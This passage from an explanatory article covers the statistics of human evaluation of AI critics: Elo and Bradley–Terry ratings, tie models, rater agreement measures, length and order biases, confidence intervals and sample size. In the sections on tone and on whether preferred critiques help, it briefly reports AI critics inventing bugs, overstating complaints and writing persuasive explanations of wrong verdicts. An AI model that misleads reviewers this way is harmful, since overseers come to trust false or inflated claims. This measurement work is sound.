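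This direct conversion may not match the fitted gap in a study with more than two critics. In the three-critic example, A beat B 70% of the time, which would give a gap of 147 points if nobody had tested C. The fitted gap is only 100 points because the results against C also affect it.

The name "Elo" covers two different calculations. In the original chess system, players' ratings change after every game:

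new rating = old rating + *K* × (result − expected result)

The result is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss, and *K* sets the size of each step. Suppose two critics start at 1500, *K* is 32, and they are compared with each other twice, winning once each. The critic that wins the second comparison will finish about 3 points ahead, although their records are identical. This may not matter for chess players, who improve or decline, but a critic doesn't change during a study. *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (2026) adds a Bradley–Terry fit to its step-by-step ratings because the fit gives the same answer in any order. McAleese and colleagues also fitted all the comparisons at once, so their order doesn't affect CriticGPT's "Elo scores".

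### Ties as an outcome of their own

The Bradley–Terry model does not allow for ties, so researchers have to either count each tie as half a win for each side or drop it. In *LLMRefine*, dropping ties nearly doubles the revised translations' lead over the originals. Their win rate rises from 61% with ties split to 70% with ties dropped, which raises the lead from about 78 Elo points to about 150.

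*From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* enters each tie as two rows of data, one win for each side, and gives each row half the usual weight. Without this halving, each tie would count twice as much as a win, and the lead of the revised translations would shrink to about 53 points.

Two older extensions of the Bradley–Terry model give ties a probability of their own. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, explain the reasoning behind each. Rao and Kupper (1967) assumed that judges can't detect very small differences and record a tie when the difference they perceive falls below a threshold. With *κ* (at least 1) for the size of that threshold, their model is

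chance that A wins = *a* ÷ (*a* + *κb*)

chance that B wins = *b* ÷ (*κa* + *b*)

and the remaining probability goes to a tie. A larger *κ* makes it harder for either side to win.

Davidson (1970) wanted the ratio of wins to losses to equal the ratio of strengths, as it does when there are no ties. He made the chance of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two chances of winning, with *ν* setting how common ties are:

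chance that A wins = *a* ÷ (*a* + *b* + *ν*√(*ab*))

chance of a tie = *ν*√(*ab*) ÷ (*a* + *b* + *ν*√(*ab*))

In both Davidson's model and Rao and Kupper's, ties become rarer as the gap in strength widens. In Davidson's, the pairs that don't tie follow the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) notes that this separates whether raters have a preference from which side they prefer, while Rao and Kupper's threshold affects both.

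With only two systems, researchers can work out Davidson's model by hand. For the revised translations and the originals, the strength ratio is 38 ÷ 16, or about 2.38, and

*ν* = 46 ÷ √(38 × 16) ≈ 1.87

As a check, strengths of 38 and 16 give a tie term of 46. The three terms then add up to 100, so the model returns the original percentages. The expected tie rate for two equally good translations is *ν* ÷ (2 + *ν*), or about 48% here. Values of *ν* from different studies may not be directly comparable, because definitions vary. Chen and colleagues write 2*ν* where the formula above has *ν*, so they would get 0.93 from the same data.

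Rao and Kupper's model also fits the three percentages exactly, with a strength ratio of 1.79 and a *κ* of 2.93. The same ratings therefore produce several different leads on the Elo scale.

| Treatment of ties | Strength ratio | Lead in Elo points |
|---|---|---|
| Half a win and half a loss | 1.56 | 78 |
| Rao and Kupper | 1.79 | 102 |
| Davidson | 2.38 | 150 |
| Left out | 2.38 | 150 |

Both tie models fit the data perfectly, so the data can't show which is right. The choice between them also matters less than the table suggests. For a hypothetical third translation system that leads the revised translations by as much as they lead the originals, Rao and Kupper's model predicts about 52% wins, 38% ties and 10% losses against the originals, and Davidson's predicts 51%, 40% and 9%. Both give a half-tie win rate of about 71%, as does the ordinary model with ties split in half. The methods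 make almost the same prediction but express it in points of different sizes, so Elo gaps aren't comparable between studies that treat ties differently.

The tie models are more useful for several systems, but they can still fit badly. Ameli and colleagues applied both to votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people ask a question, see answers from two unnamed chatbots, and choose the better one or a tie. With a single tie parameter for all pairs, the errors on ties exceeded 10%. They then gave each pair its own parameter, combining separate contributions from the two chatbots, and reduced the errors about a hundredfold. But they had a very large set of votes, and a study of four critics on 200 items could hardly estimate so many parameters reliably.

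### Do ties show that two systems are equal?

Counting a tie as half a win for each system pulls their ratings together. This makes sense if a tie is evidence that the systems are equally good. But a weak critic and a strong one will also tie on a program whose bug is obvious, and that tie reveals little about either of them.

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, tested whether ties contain useful information about the models' strength. They used three sets of 24,000 to 106,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, in which 30–40% of votes were ties. They went through the votes in order, predicting each outcome from the current ratings and then updating the ratings. They repeated this without updating the ratings after ties, but still predicted every outcome, including ties.

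Predictions became slightly more accurate when ties left the ratings unchanged. For step-by-step Elo ratings on one set of votes, accuracy rose from 43.9% to 45.0%. On average, the relative gain was between 0.5% and 3%, depending on the rating system. Skipping the same number of updates at random made almost no difference, so the gain didn't come simply from using less data. If ties were good evidence of equal strength, ignoring them should have made the predictions worse.

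To see when ties occur, Tang and colleagues then had GPT-4.1 rate 3,000 questions for difficulty and subjectivity. Ties were 37% more likely on the easiest questions and 35% more likely on the most objective ones. The gap between the two models' ratings had little effect, except that ties were 4% to 11% less likely when the gap was in the widest tenth. GPT-4.1's difficulty ratings may contain errors, but the result fits the case of the obvious bug.

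Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, found by contrast that ties in Chatbot Arena votes were concentrated in pairs of models with nearly even wins and losses. Lee measured closeness by how the two models did against each other, while Tang and colleagues used the gap between overall ratings, which also reflect results against other models. That could account for some of the disagreement. The findings are also partly compatible, because an easy question and two similar models can each lead to a tie.

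*Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) applies the Bradley–Terry, Davidson and Rao–Kupper models to answers that are either right or wrong. Two LLMs tie on a question when both are right or both are wrong, so a test full of very easy questions would produce many ties between LLMs of quite different ability. Harder questions could reduce the number of ties without any change in the LLMs.

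Whether researchers should drop ties depends on what they want to know. If they want to know which critic is better when it matters, the decided win rate is a reasonable choice. If they want to know how much a team would gain by switching critics, the easy programs belong in the calculation because the team will have to review those too.

### When one scale misleads

Any single scale assumes that preferences form an order: if raters prefer A to B and B to C, they should also prefer A to C. Groups of sensible people can easily break this rule. Suppose equal numbers of raters hold these three views:

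| Raters' priority | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding every serious bug | A | B | C |
| Avoiding false claims | B | C | A |
| Being brief | C | A | B |

Two-thirds of the raters prefer critic A to critic B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A, which forms a *cycle*. Each critic wins half of its comparisons, so the Bradley–Terry model gives all three the same strength and predicts an even split for every pair, which is wrong by 17 percentage points each time. Collecting more votes would only make the wrong ratings more precise. A separate rating for each group of raters would describe their preferences exactly.

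Huang, Sun and Yang (2026), in *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs*, address cycles in comparisons made by language models instead of people. They warn that both the Bradley–Terry and Davidson models force cyclic preferences into one order, which can make a ranking unstable or distorted. To reduce this, they reword each prompt in several ways, measure how many cycles each version produces, discard the versions with too many, and fit the ratings to the remaining comparisons.

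This may work well if the cycles come from a judge that reacts to small changes in wording. With human raters, it could remove the items where people want different things from a critique. The remaining comparisons would fit one scale better because the researchers had selected them for that purpose, so the good fit wouldn't show that the scale describes the original preferences.

Huang and colleagues also count it as a contradiction when A ties with B and B ties with C, but A and C don't tie. That pattern can be consistent if A is slightly better than B and B is slightly better than C, because a rater may notice the difference between A and C but not the two smaller ones. Such results are expected under Rao and Kupper's threshold, so researchers shouldn't discard an item for this reason alone.

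A cycle can only appear if raters compare all the systems with one another. Xu and colleagues had people compare their method with six alternatives, but not the alternatives with each other. Similarly, the human evaluation of the RCO critic, described earlier, compared three opponents only with RCO. The Bradley–Terry model fits any results from this design perfectly, because each opponent's strength has to match only one win rate, so the fit is no evidence that one scale is appropriate. Inbasekar and colleagues, by contrast, had people compare all 15 pairs of their six video models, so the fitted ratings can be checked against each pair's results.

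## How far do raters agree, and what sways them?

If two raters would often disagree about the same pair, a win rate depends on who judged it as well as on the quality of the critiques. Researchers therefore often have two people judge the same items and measure how often they agree.

The simplest measure is *percentage agreement*, the share of items on which both raters gave the same answer. It is easy to understand, but raters would sometimes agree even if they were guessing. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

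kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Researchers estimate chance agreement from how often each rater gives each answer, assuming the two raters answer independently. If one rater says "yes" to 60% of items and the other to 70%, they would both say "yes" to 42% by chance and both say "no" to 12%, so chance agreement is 54%. Kappa is 1 when raters always agree, 0 when they agree as often as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less often.

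### The same 90% with two different kappas

Suppose two raters check 100 critiques from each of two critics and record whether each critique contains an invented bug.

| | Critic A | Critic B |
|---|---|---|
| Both raters see an invented bug | 45 | 0 |
| Only the first rater sees one | 5 | 5 |
| Only the second rater sees one | 5 | 5 |
| Neither rater sees one | 45 | 90 |
| Percentage agreement | 90% | 90% |
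| Chance agreement | 50% | 90.5% |
| Kappa | 0.80 | −0.05 |

For critic B, each rater answers "no" 95 times in 100. Chance agreement is therefore 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905, and

kappa = (0.90 − 0.905) ÷ (1 − 0.905) ≈ −0.05

Two equally careful raters could produce both columns. If each misjudges about 5% of critiques, and half of A's critiques but none of B's contain an invented bug, the expected counts almost exactly match the table. A low kappa therefore doesn't prove that the raters were careless, and kappas from studies with very different shares of "yes" and "no" aren't comparable.

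The −0.05 still reflects a real lack of agreement, more than a quirk of the formula. The raters marked ten of B's critiques between them and never marked the same one, so these ratings can't be used to pick out B's invented bugs.

### When both raters always give the same answer

*PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tested whether AI assistants set aside a user's previously stated preference at the right times. In one test item, the user drinks only hand-poured coffee but has only enough credit for coffee from the self-serve urn. Two annotators independently checked 200 pairs of such situations.

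| Question for the annotators | Judgments | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should the preference guide the answer here? | 400 | 99.25% | 0.985 |
| Is the preference still valid? | 400 | 100% | undefined |
| Is the request natural and answerable? | 400 | 97.75% | −0.010 |
| Do the two situations make a controlled comparison? | 200 | 99.5% | 0 |
| Is this reply acceptable? | 1,580 | 87.72% | 0.728 |

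The annotators agreed least often about the replies, but kappa for the replies is the second highest. Both annotators answered "yes" all 400 times when asked whether the preference was still valid. Chance agreement is therefore 100%, and kappa is undefined because its formula gives 0 ÷ 0.

When two annotators judged whether the request was natural, one rejected three situations and the other rejected six, with none in common. At those rates, they would agree 97.77% of the time by chance, just above the 97.75% observed, so kappa was −0.01. Kappa is very unstable with so few rejections. If the two had shared one rejection, it would have been about 0.21.

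Lu and colleagues conclude that agreement on the dominant category doesn't establish agreement on the exceptions. The 100% result is unsurprising, since they wrote the situations so that the preference stayed valid. But two annotators who clicked "yes" without reading would have produced the same result. Including a few clearly outdated preferences would have shown whether the annotators were paying attention.

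Some statisticians prefer coefficients that estimate chance agreement differently. *Gwet's coefficient*, also called AC1, uses the same formula as kappa with a different value for chance agreement. For a yes-or-no question, that value is 2*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the average share of "yes" answers. When nearly all answers are the same, it is close to 0, while kappa's is close to 1. Gwet's coefficient would be about 0.98 for the natural requests and 0.89 for critic B.

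This measure is based on the idea that raters agree by chance only when they guess, and that lopsided answers suggest they seldom guess. That is reasonable for careful annotators, but it fails for two raters who always click "yes" without reading, because they would get a perfect score of 1.

The *Brennan–Prediger coefficient* sets chance agreement to one divided by the number of categories, which assumes that a guessing rater would choose each category equally often. It is 0.80 for both critics. Krippendorff's alpha depends on the category shares much as kappa does.

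Critic B's ratings can therefore yield agreement scores of −0.05, 0.80 or 0.89, depending on what the researchers assume about guessing. Publishing the counts helps, as does reporting agreement for each answer separately. When one rater saw an invented bug, the other also saw it in 90% of cases for critic A and in none for critic B.

### Agreeing on the facts but not on the preference

McAleese and colleagues measured how far contractors agreed on several parts of CriticGPT's rating form. The contractors agreed most on whether a critique included the reference bug, and clearly less on whether it was comprehensive or contained nitpicks.

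Contractors often disagreed about which of two critiques was better overall, especially on ordinary ChatGPT code that had received a low rating and came without a carefully written bug description. They agreed considerably more on code with inserted bugs, which came with a description.

The bug description probably helped, but this comparison can't show how much, because the code differed too. Inserted bugs were more severe on average, so a critique that missed one was easier to mark down. A better test would have raters judge the same critiques with and without the description. The low agreement also doesn't apply directly to CriticGPT's 63% preference rate on natural bugs, because raters in that evaluation saw bug descriptions too.

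The treatment of ties also affected the agreement figures. McAleese and colleagues settled ties at random before they compared raters. Suppose two raters both record ties on the same 40 of 100 pairs and agree on the other 60. Their agreement is 100% if a tie counts as an answer, but only about 80% if each rater's ties are settled separately at random. Random settlement can therefore count a shared tie as disagreement, but it keeps the agreement expected by chance near 50% when neither side is favoured overall, which makes it easier to compare studies with different tie rates.

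Percentages are also hard to compare when raters have three options. The students who judged the RCO critic agreed 61% of the time on critiques and 77% on refinements. If their individual answers were split between wins, ties and losses in the same proportions as the combined verdicts, the kappas would be roughly 0.37 and 0.64, a wider gap than the one between the percentages.

Raters can also agree on the facts and still prefer different critiques. *Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?* (Ghiasvand, Amirizaniani and colleagues, 2026) reports an example, although its judges were language models. Four judges saw the same pairs of photograph critiques, one written by a model and one by a person in an online photography forum, and chose the one that would be more useful to the photographer. When the model-written critiques came from InternVL3-8B, a small model, GPT-4o preferred them in 81% of pairs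 and Claude Opus 5 in 9%.

The judges rated how similar the two critiques in each pair were in substance, on a scale from 1 to 5, and any two judges were within a point of each other on 98% of pairs. That figure somewhat overstates their agreement, because most ratings were near 2, which left little room to differ. But their ratings also rose and fell together, with an average rank correlation of 0.86. The judges seem to have read the critiques in much the same way but wanted different things from them.

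People found even the similarity question difficult. Two human annotators gave the same rating to 31.8% of 150 pairs and were within one point of each other on 73.6%.

### Would twenty raters agree with three?

Low agreement between two raters doesn't mean that each is nearly always guessing. Suppose every pair has a better critique, and each rater independently identifies it with probability *a*. Then

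agreement = *a*² + (1 − *a*)²

Two raters who are each right about 72% of the time would agree on 60% of pairs. A majority of three such raters would be right about 81% of the time, which is one reason researchers combine votes.

That calculation wrongly assumes that all pairs are equally hard. Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026) looked at how stable small majorities are in *SPEECHCRITIC*, a study of recorded speech. Native Japanese listeners heard an English sentence and two Japanese versions of it, then chose the better version. Most comparisons received three judgments. To test whether a majority of three would hold in a larger panel, the researchers also had all 20 listeners judge the same 30 comparisons.

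The researchers don't report how often three listeners would have reached the same verdict as the 20. Of the 14 shared comparisons in the test set, ten had a majority of at least 16 of the 20 listeners, and four had a smaller one. The table shows what those levels of division would mean for three raters chosen at random from a large population.

| Raters in the population who prefer A | Majority of three prefers A | All three agree | Unanimous votes that go to B |
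|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97% | 73% | under 1% |
| 80% | 90% | 52% | 2% |
| 60% | 65% | 28% | 23% |

Three raters are usually enough to identify the majority preference when it is strong. When the population is split 60 to 40, most of the three will prefer the less popular side about a third of the time, and even a unanimous vote is fairly weak evidence of what the majority prefers. Adding seventeen raters would identify the majority more reliably, but it wouldn't mean that the minority was wrong.

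Huo and colleagues report that a randomly chosen listener agreed with the panel's majority 85.8% of the time, a measure they call mildly optimistic. The listener's own vote helped to form that majority, so even three people tossing coins would agree with their own majority 75% of the time on average. Among the test comparisons with exactly three votes, 160 were unanimous and 116 were split, so two randomly chosen listeners agreed about 72% of the time, compared with 50% for coin tosses. On either measure, the listeners were a little under halfway from chance to perfect agreement.

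The same researchers also collected preferences between written explanations, which are closer to critiques. Ten Japanese speakers listened to the recordings, read two model-written explanations of which recording was better, and chose the better explanation or called the two equally good. They also answered four narrower questions. When 22 of these comparisons were repeated, the overall answers matched 27% of the time, while random answers among three options would match about a third of the time. Agreement on the narrower questions ranged from 41% to 64%.

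Even when individual verdicts are noisy, together they can show a clear preference. In one comparison of two models, raters judged which explanation gave better audible evidence. They preferred the first model's explanations 11 times and the second's once, and saw no meaningful difference 16 times. Random errors rarely produce a split as lopsided as 11 to 1, but shared biases easily can. Shared biases also don't lower agreement, since two raters who always choose the longer critique will agree on every pair.

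### Longer critiques

Models often write much longer critiques than people do. In the part of CriticGPT's training data that included critiques by both, human critiques averaged 126 tokens (words or pieces of words) and model critiques 310. In the study of photographs, the forum's critiques averaged 54 words. The nine models averaged between 101 and 151 words when asked for 50 to 150. Without a limit, two of the larger ones wrote about 375 to 397 words, roughly seven times the human average.

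Longer critiques often point out more real flaws, so preferring them isn't necessarily a bias. To find out how much length mattered, Ghiasvand and colleagues asked the models for critiques of only 30 to 60 words and repeated the comparisons with human critiques. The table gives the average share of pairs in which the four judges preferred the model's critique.

| Model | Asked for 50–150 words | Asked for 30–60 words |
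|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 94.2% | 86.2% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 92.2% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 80.2% | 60.8% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 74.5% | 57.5% |
| InternVL3-8B | 35.0% | 27.8% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 33.5% | 28.7% |

Every model did 5 to 19 points worse with shorter critiques, but the four stronger ones still beat the human critiques. Length therefore explains part of their advantage, but probably not all of it. The shorter limit also removed content, so the drop doesn't measure length bias alone. The judges were language models, so the effect on people could be much larger or smaller.

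The human and model critiques also seem to have served different purposes. People mentioned composition in 48% of their critiques and most other aspects of a photograph much less often. The models mentioned composition in at least 97% of theirs and covered most other aspects two to six times as often as people did. A judge who values thoroughness will like this broader coverage, but a photographer who asked about one problem may not.

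Zeng, Luo and colleagues (2025) saw a similar pattern in *MM-CRITIC* when GPT-4.1 scored critiques of answers to questions about images. Critiques from a model with 32 billion parameters scored 8.2 out of 10, while those from a related model with 72 billion scored 6.9. The researchers attribute the smaller model's higher score to its longer critiques. Those critiques may also have been more useful, and a correlation between length and score can't rule that out.

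A randomised experiment could separate the effect of length from that of content. Researchers would pad a critique with sentences that restate the question or describe the code without making any new claim, then randomly assign raters to the original or the padded version. Any systematic difference in the ratings would come from the padding.

In an ordinary comparison, researchers can at least report results separately by which critique was longer. Suppose critic A wins 64 of the 80 pairs in which its critique is longer and 8 of the 20 in which it is shorter. Its overall win rate is 72%, but the average of its rates in the two groups (80% and 40%) is only 60%. That average is a rough estimate of how often A would win if the two critics wrote the longer critique equally often. Researchers still can't tell from it whether the longer critiques won because of their length or because they found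 more problems.

### Order, tone and expertise

Raters who favor the first text they read can affect both the win rate and agreement between raters. Suppose a rater picks the first critique on 20% of pairs regardless of content, and prefers critic A's on 70% of the rest. If A's critique always comes first, A wins 76% of comparisons. If the order is random, A wins 66%. Random order therefore favors neither critic, but it understates the true 70% preference for A.

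When raters favor a critique because of its position, their agreement depends on whether they see the pair in the same order. Two people who always choose the first critique will agree on every pair if they see the same order and on none if they see opposite orders. Researchers can avoid inflated agreement by randomizing the order separately for each rater. They can also count how often the first critique wins, which should be close to half the time under random order. A large departure from half shows that raters favor one position.

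Tone is harder to randomise, because it is part of the critique. One of CriticGPT's published samples involved a function meant to open files only from a directory called "/safedir". The critique included a correct warning that someone could get around the program's check with a similarly named directory. It also included a warning that opening the file in read mode "could create unintended vulnerabilities", and ended with the statement that the issues "must be addressed".

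McAleese and colleagues say that this critique catches a real security flaw but overstates its other complaints. A rater who knows security can discount those complaints, but other raters may take them as serious too, because they are worded with much the same confidence as the real warning. In another sample, on encryption, the researchers say that at least one comment describes an invented bug, but they don't say which. A reader without specialist knowledge would have to look up the facts or trust the critic.

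These samples show how tone could mislead a rater, but not how often it does. To measure that, researchers could write the same claims in confident and in cautious language, then test both versions on experts and non-experts.

### Does the preferred critique help?

A preference for a critique is useful evidence if the critique also helps people judge the answer correctly. Researchers can test this directly when they know the truth in advance. The experiment with misleading summaries, described earlier, showed that critiques help readers find planted flaws. But it compared readers who had critiques with readers who had none, so it can't show whether the critiques people prefer are the ones that help most. Researchers could adapt the design by giving each reader critiques from one of two critics, then checking whether the critic that raters prefer also helps readers find more flaws.

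McAleese and colleagues tried a similar check on difficult programming-contest problems. For each problem, they sampled many ChatGPT solutions and used test suites to find one that passed and one that failed. Contractors saw both solutions, each with a model-written critique, and had 20 minutes to decide which was correct, without running the code. The critiques didn't help them significantly.

The researchers suspect the comparison was lopsided. They needed many samples to find a correct solution to such hard problems, but gave the critic only one attempt at each critique, and it couldn't spot the bugs. They also used an early critic without the search step that CriticGPT later had. The failure shows that a critic can be too weak to help on hard problems, where raters are also least able to notice. Given these limits, it doesn't show that people preferred useless critiques in the main evaluation.

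Critiques can also change raters' minds when no one knows beforehand whether an answer is flawed. The researchers ran CriticGPT on a large set of ChatGPT answers, mostly not code, that a first rater had called "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem, another person reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, second raters lowered the ratings of "flawless" answers by a similar amount only 6% of the time.

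The most likely explanation is that the critiques drew attention to real problems, which one person can easily miss. But some reviewers may have accepted false or exaggerated claims, and the two percentages don't distinguish these effects. They also cover different sets of answers, because the 24% includes only those in which the critic had reported a problem. Mixing false critiques with real ones would show how often reviewers accept a problem that isn't there.

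The study of recorded speech gives more direct evidence that people can prefer a persuasive explanation of a wrong judgment. Huo and colleagues compared explanations by two of their models, which averaged about 488 and 322 tokens. Raters preferred the longer explanations in 15 of 25 judgments and the shorter ones in 5. They also thought the longer ones gave better audible evidence, by 13 to 2. Both models had chosen the same recording in every pair, so a better choice of recording doesn't explain the raters' preference.

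The longer explanations had an advantage mainly when at least one detailed verdict was wrong, such as which speaker's timing was better, or when both models had chosen the wrong recording. They had this advantage even though, under the instructions, claiming a difference the rater couldn't hear was worse than saying nothing. The researchers think raters may be biased towards wordy or persuasive text.

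With only 25 judgments, the pattern is only suggestive. The two models' outputs also differed in length, detail and style, and "wrong" meant contrary to the majority of a panel that usually had three listeners, which is an unreliable standard for close pairs. Studies of critiques with reference flaws could easily include the same check by reporting preferences separately for critiques that found the flaw and critiques that missed it. Readers could then see whether raters still prefer a critic when it is wrong.

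## How much can a small sample show?

If researchers report results separately for critiques that found the flaw and critiques that missed it, each group contains fewer comparisons, so chance affects the results more. They can calculate how much if they know the number of wins, ties and losses and how many separate items the comparisons came from.

### Comparing a result with coin tosses

Researchers use the *sign test* to compare the split between wins and losses with what a fair coin would produce. They leave out ties. When raters judged audible evidence in the study of recorded speech, for example, one model won 11 times and the other once, with 16 ties. If the 12 decided judgements were independent, the calculation would be:

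1. Twelve coin tosses can turn out in 2¹², or 4,096, equally likely ways.
2. One of these gives 12 heads and 12 of them give 11 heads, so 13 are at least as lopsided as the result.
3. Another 13 are just as lopsided in the other direction.
4. The p-value is 26 ÷ 4,096, or about 0.006.

The p-value depends on the number of pairs as well as the percentages. In *LLMRefine*, the revised translations won 38% of comparisons, tied 46% and lost 16%. With 100 pairs, that would be 38 wins and 16 losses, and *p* would be about 0.004. With 50 pairs, it would be 19 wins and 8 losses, and *p* would be 0.052, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. *LLMRefine* used 465 pairs, so chance is not a plausible explanation for its result.

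### Three intervals for 19 wins and 8 losses

An interval is more informative than a p-value because it also shows how large the preference might be. In the example with 50 items, the decided win rate is 19 out of 27, or 70.4%. Researchers could calculate a 95% interval around it in at least three ways.

| Method | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 53.1% to 87.6% |
| Wilson interval | 51.5% to 84.1% |
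| Exact interval | 49.8% to 86.2% |

The normal approximation takes the observed rate and adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors. The *Wilson interval* is less simple. With *p* now standing for the observed win rate, *n* for the number of decided pairs, and *z* for 1.96,

centre = (*p* + *z*²/2*n*) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

half-width = *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

The centre is close to the win rate after adding two wins and two losses to the data. This addition moves extreme results towards 50%, but has less effect as the number of pairs grows. The *exact interval* uses the same kind of counting as the sign test, and contains every true win rate that the observed result doesn't rule out. It includes 50% here because the sign test gave a p-value just above 0.05.

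For the same 27 pairs, the Wilson interval excludes 50% and the exact interval includes it. Reporting only "significant" or "not significant" would therefore reflect the choice of method as much as the raters' preferences. Both intervals are consistent with a strong preference for the revised translations, and with at most a slight preference against them.

In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) recommends the normal approximation for tests of language models. It relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results roughly follows a bell curve. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue that many tests are too small for this. They simulated 80,000 sets of results with 3 to 100 questions each. Even with 100 questions, 95% intervals from the normal approximation contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap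 intervals also fell short of 95%. Wilson intervals did well, while exact intervals tended to be wider than necessary.

The simulated true rates were spread evenly from 0% to 100%, and the normal approximation is worst near the ends. For a true rate of 50% and 100 decided pairs, its interval contains the true rate about 94.3% of the time. The two recommendations therefore differ less for close contests than for one-sided ones, but a Wilson interval is so easy to calculate that there's little reason not to use it.

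Bowyer and colleagues also recommend Bayesian intervals. The simplest version starts by treating all true win rates as equally plausible, then updates on the data. For 19 wins and 8 losses, this gives a probability of about 98% that the true rate is above one half. Unlike a p-value, this is the probability that raters really prefer one side, but it depends on the starting assumption.

These methods apply to the decided win rate. For the half-tie win rate, with *w* and *l* as the shares of wins and losses and *n* now as the number of all comparisons, the standard error is

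√((*w* + *l* − (*w* − *l*)²) ÷ 4*n*)

This comes from scoring each win +1, each tie 0 and each loss −1. The average score is the net preference, *w* − *l*, and the variance of a single score is *w* + *l* − (*w* − *l*)². Dividing by *n* gives the variance of the average. The half-tie rate changes half as much as net preference, so its variance is a quarter as large.

With *LLMRefine*'s percentages and 100 items, the standard error is 3.5 points and the 95% interval is 61% plus or minus 7 points. With 50 items, the margin is about 10 points. Without ties, a 61% win rate would have a margin of nearly 10 points even with 100 items. Ties narrow the interval because each one counts as exactly half a win. They also pull the rate towards 50%, so a narrower interval doesn't necessarily mean stronger evidence of a difference.

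### Shepherd and ChatGPT on seven datasets

In the human evaluation of Shepherd, Wang and colleagues reported a win rate against ChatGPT for each of seven datasets.

| Dataset | Items | Shepherd's win rate | Equivalent points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm | 50 | 38.0% | 19 |
| FairEval | 50 | 59.0% | 29.5 |
| CosmosQA | 50 | 39.0% | 19.5 |
| OBQA | 50 | 49.0% | 24.5 |
| PIQA | 50 | 43.0% | 21.5 |
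| TruthfulQA | 50 | 52.0% | 26 |
| CritiqueEval | 52 | 66.3% | 34.5 |
| All | 352 | 49.6% | 174.5 |

The half points suggest that the researchers counted ties as half a win, although averaging two raters per item could also produce them. The table of win rates doesn't give the number of ties. With no ties, the 95% margin for 50 items would be about 14 points, and only CritiqueEval would differ from 50% by more than that. If a third of the comparisons were ties, the margin would be about 11 points, and AlpacaFarm and CosmosQA would be borderline.

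CritiqueEval looks like a clear win for Shepherd, but it is the most extreme of seven results. If the two critics were equally good on every dataset, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 in seven independent tests could be as high as

1 − 0.95⁷ ≈ 30%

The simplest remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, in which researchers multiply each p-value by the number of tests. Whether CritiqueEval passes depends on the number of ties, which is missing. Shepherd's 34.5 points out of 52 mean it had 17 more wins than losses, so each possible number of ties determines the number of wins and losses.

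| Ties | Wins–losses | 95% margin, half-tie rate | Sign test *p* | *p* × 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34–17 | 12.7 points | 0.024 | 0.17 |
| 15 | 27–10 | 10.6 points | 0.0076 | 0.053 |
| 17 | 26–9 | 10.2 points | 0.0060 | 0.042 |
| 25 | 22–5 | 8.7 points | 0.0015 | 0.011 |

The result remains significant after correction if at least 17 of the items, about a third, were ties. Other comparisons of critiques have had tie rates of 30% to 50%, so that many ties is quite possible. The correction would also be unnecessary if the researchers had named CritiqueEval as their main test in advance. They had a good reason to treat it separately, because they built it from questions posted after both models' training data ended.

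But CritiqueEval came from Reddit, which also supplied some of the feedback that Shepherd trained on. Shepherd may have learned what useful feedback looks like there, so its lead might not extend to other questions. GPT-4 also preferred Shepherd on this dataset, with a win rate of 61.5%. This adds some support from a different judge, but on the same 52 items, so the sample of questions is no larger.

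Testing all seven datasets together avoids singling one out. Without ties, a chi-squared test of whether the seven rates differ by more than chance gives a p-value of about 0.035, and it would be lower with ties. Shepherd probably did better on some datasets than on others, even though the evidence for most datasets is weak on its own.

Wang and colleagues describe the two critics as tied overall. Without ties, the 95% interval around Shepherd's 49.6% runs from about 44% to 55%. To support a claim of equality, researchers can decide in advance the largest difference they would ignore, then check whether the interval fits within it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses equivalence tests of this kind, which conventionally use a 90% interval. Shepherd's would run from 45.2% to 54.0%, which supports equality if differences of up to 5 points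 from 50% don't matter, but not if a 3-point difference does. Even if the critics are equal on average, one may be better for some kinds of question and worse for others.

Confidence intervals account for chance but not for errors in a table. Wang and colleagues report an average win rate of 72.4% against Alpaca, but the seven rates beside it average 75.1%. In their table of human scores, ChatGPT's average across all the datasets is 4.59, which is higher than its best score on any single dataset, 4.56.

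### How many comparisons are enough?

A study's *power* is its chance of detecting a difference that really exists. Researchers often aim for 80%. If *q* is the true decided win rate, and significance means a p-value below 0.05, the number of decided pairs they need is about

*n* = (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(*q*(1 − *q*)))² ÷ (*q* − 0.5)²

| True preference | Decided pairs needed | Comparisons needed if 46% are ties |
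|---|---|---|
| 55 to 45 | 783 | about 1,450 |
| 60 to 40 | 194 | about 360 |
| 65 to 35 | 85 | about 157 |
| 70 to 30 | 47 | about 87 |

To detect a lead half as large, researchers need roughly four times as many pairs. Most studies are too small to detect modest preferences reliably. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of how researchers evaluate generated text, cites a median of 100 texts per human evaluation. With 100 comparisons and no ties, a sign test would detect a true preference of 60 to 40 a little less than half the time. If 46% of the comparisons were ties, it would do so less than a third of the time.

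Card and colleagues (2020) found in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* that experiments with too little statistical power are widespread in language research. As a result, researchers miss real improvements, and the significant differences they do find tend to be exaggerated, especially if they publish only those.

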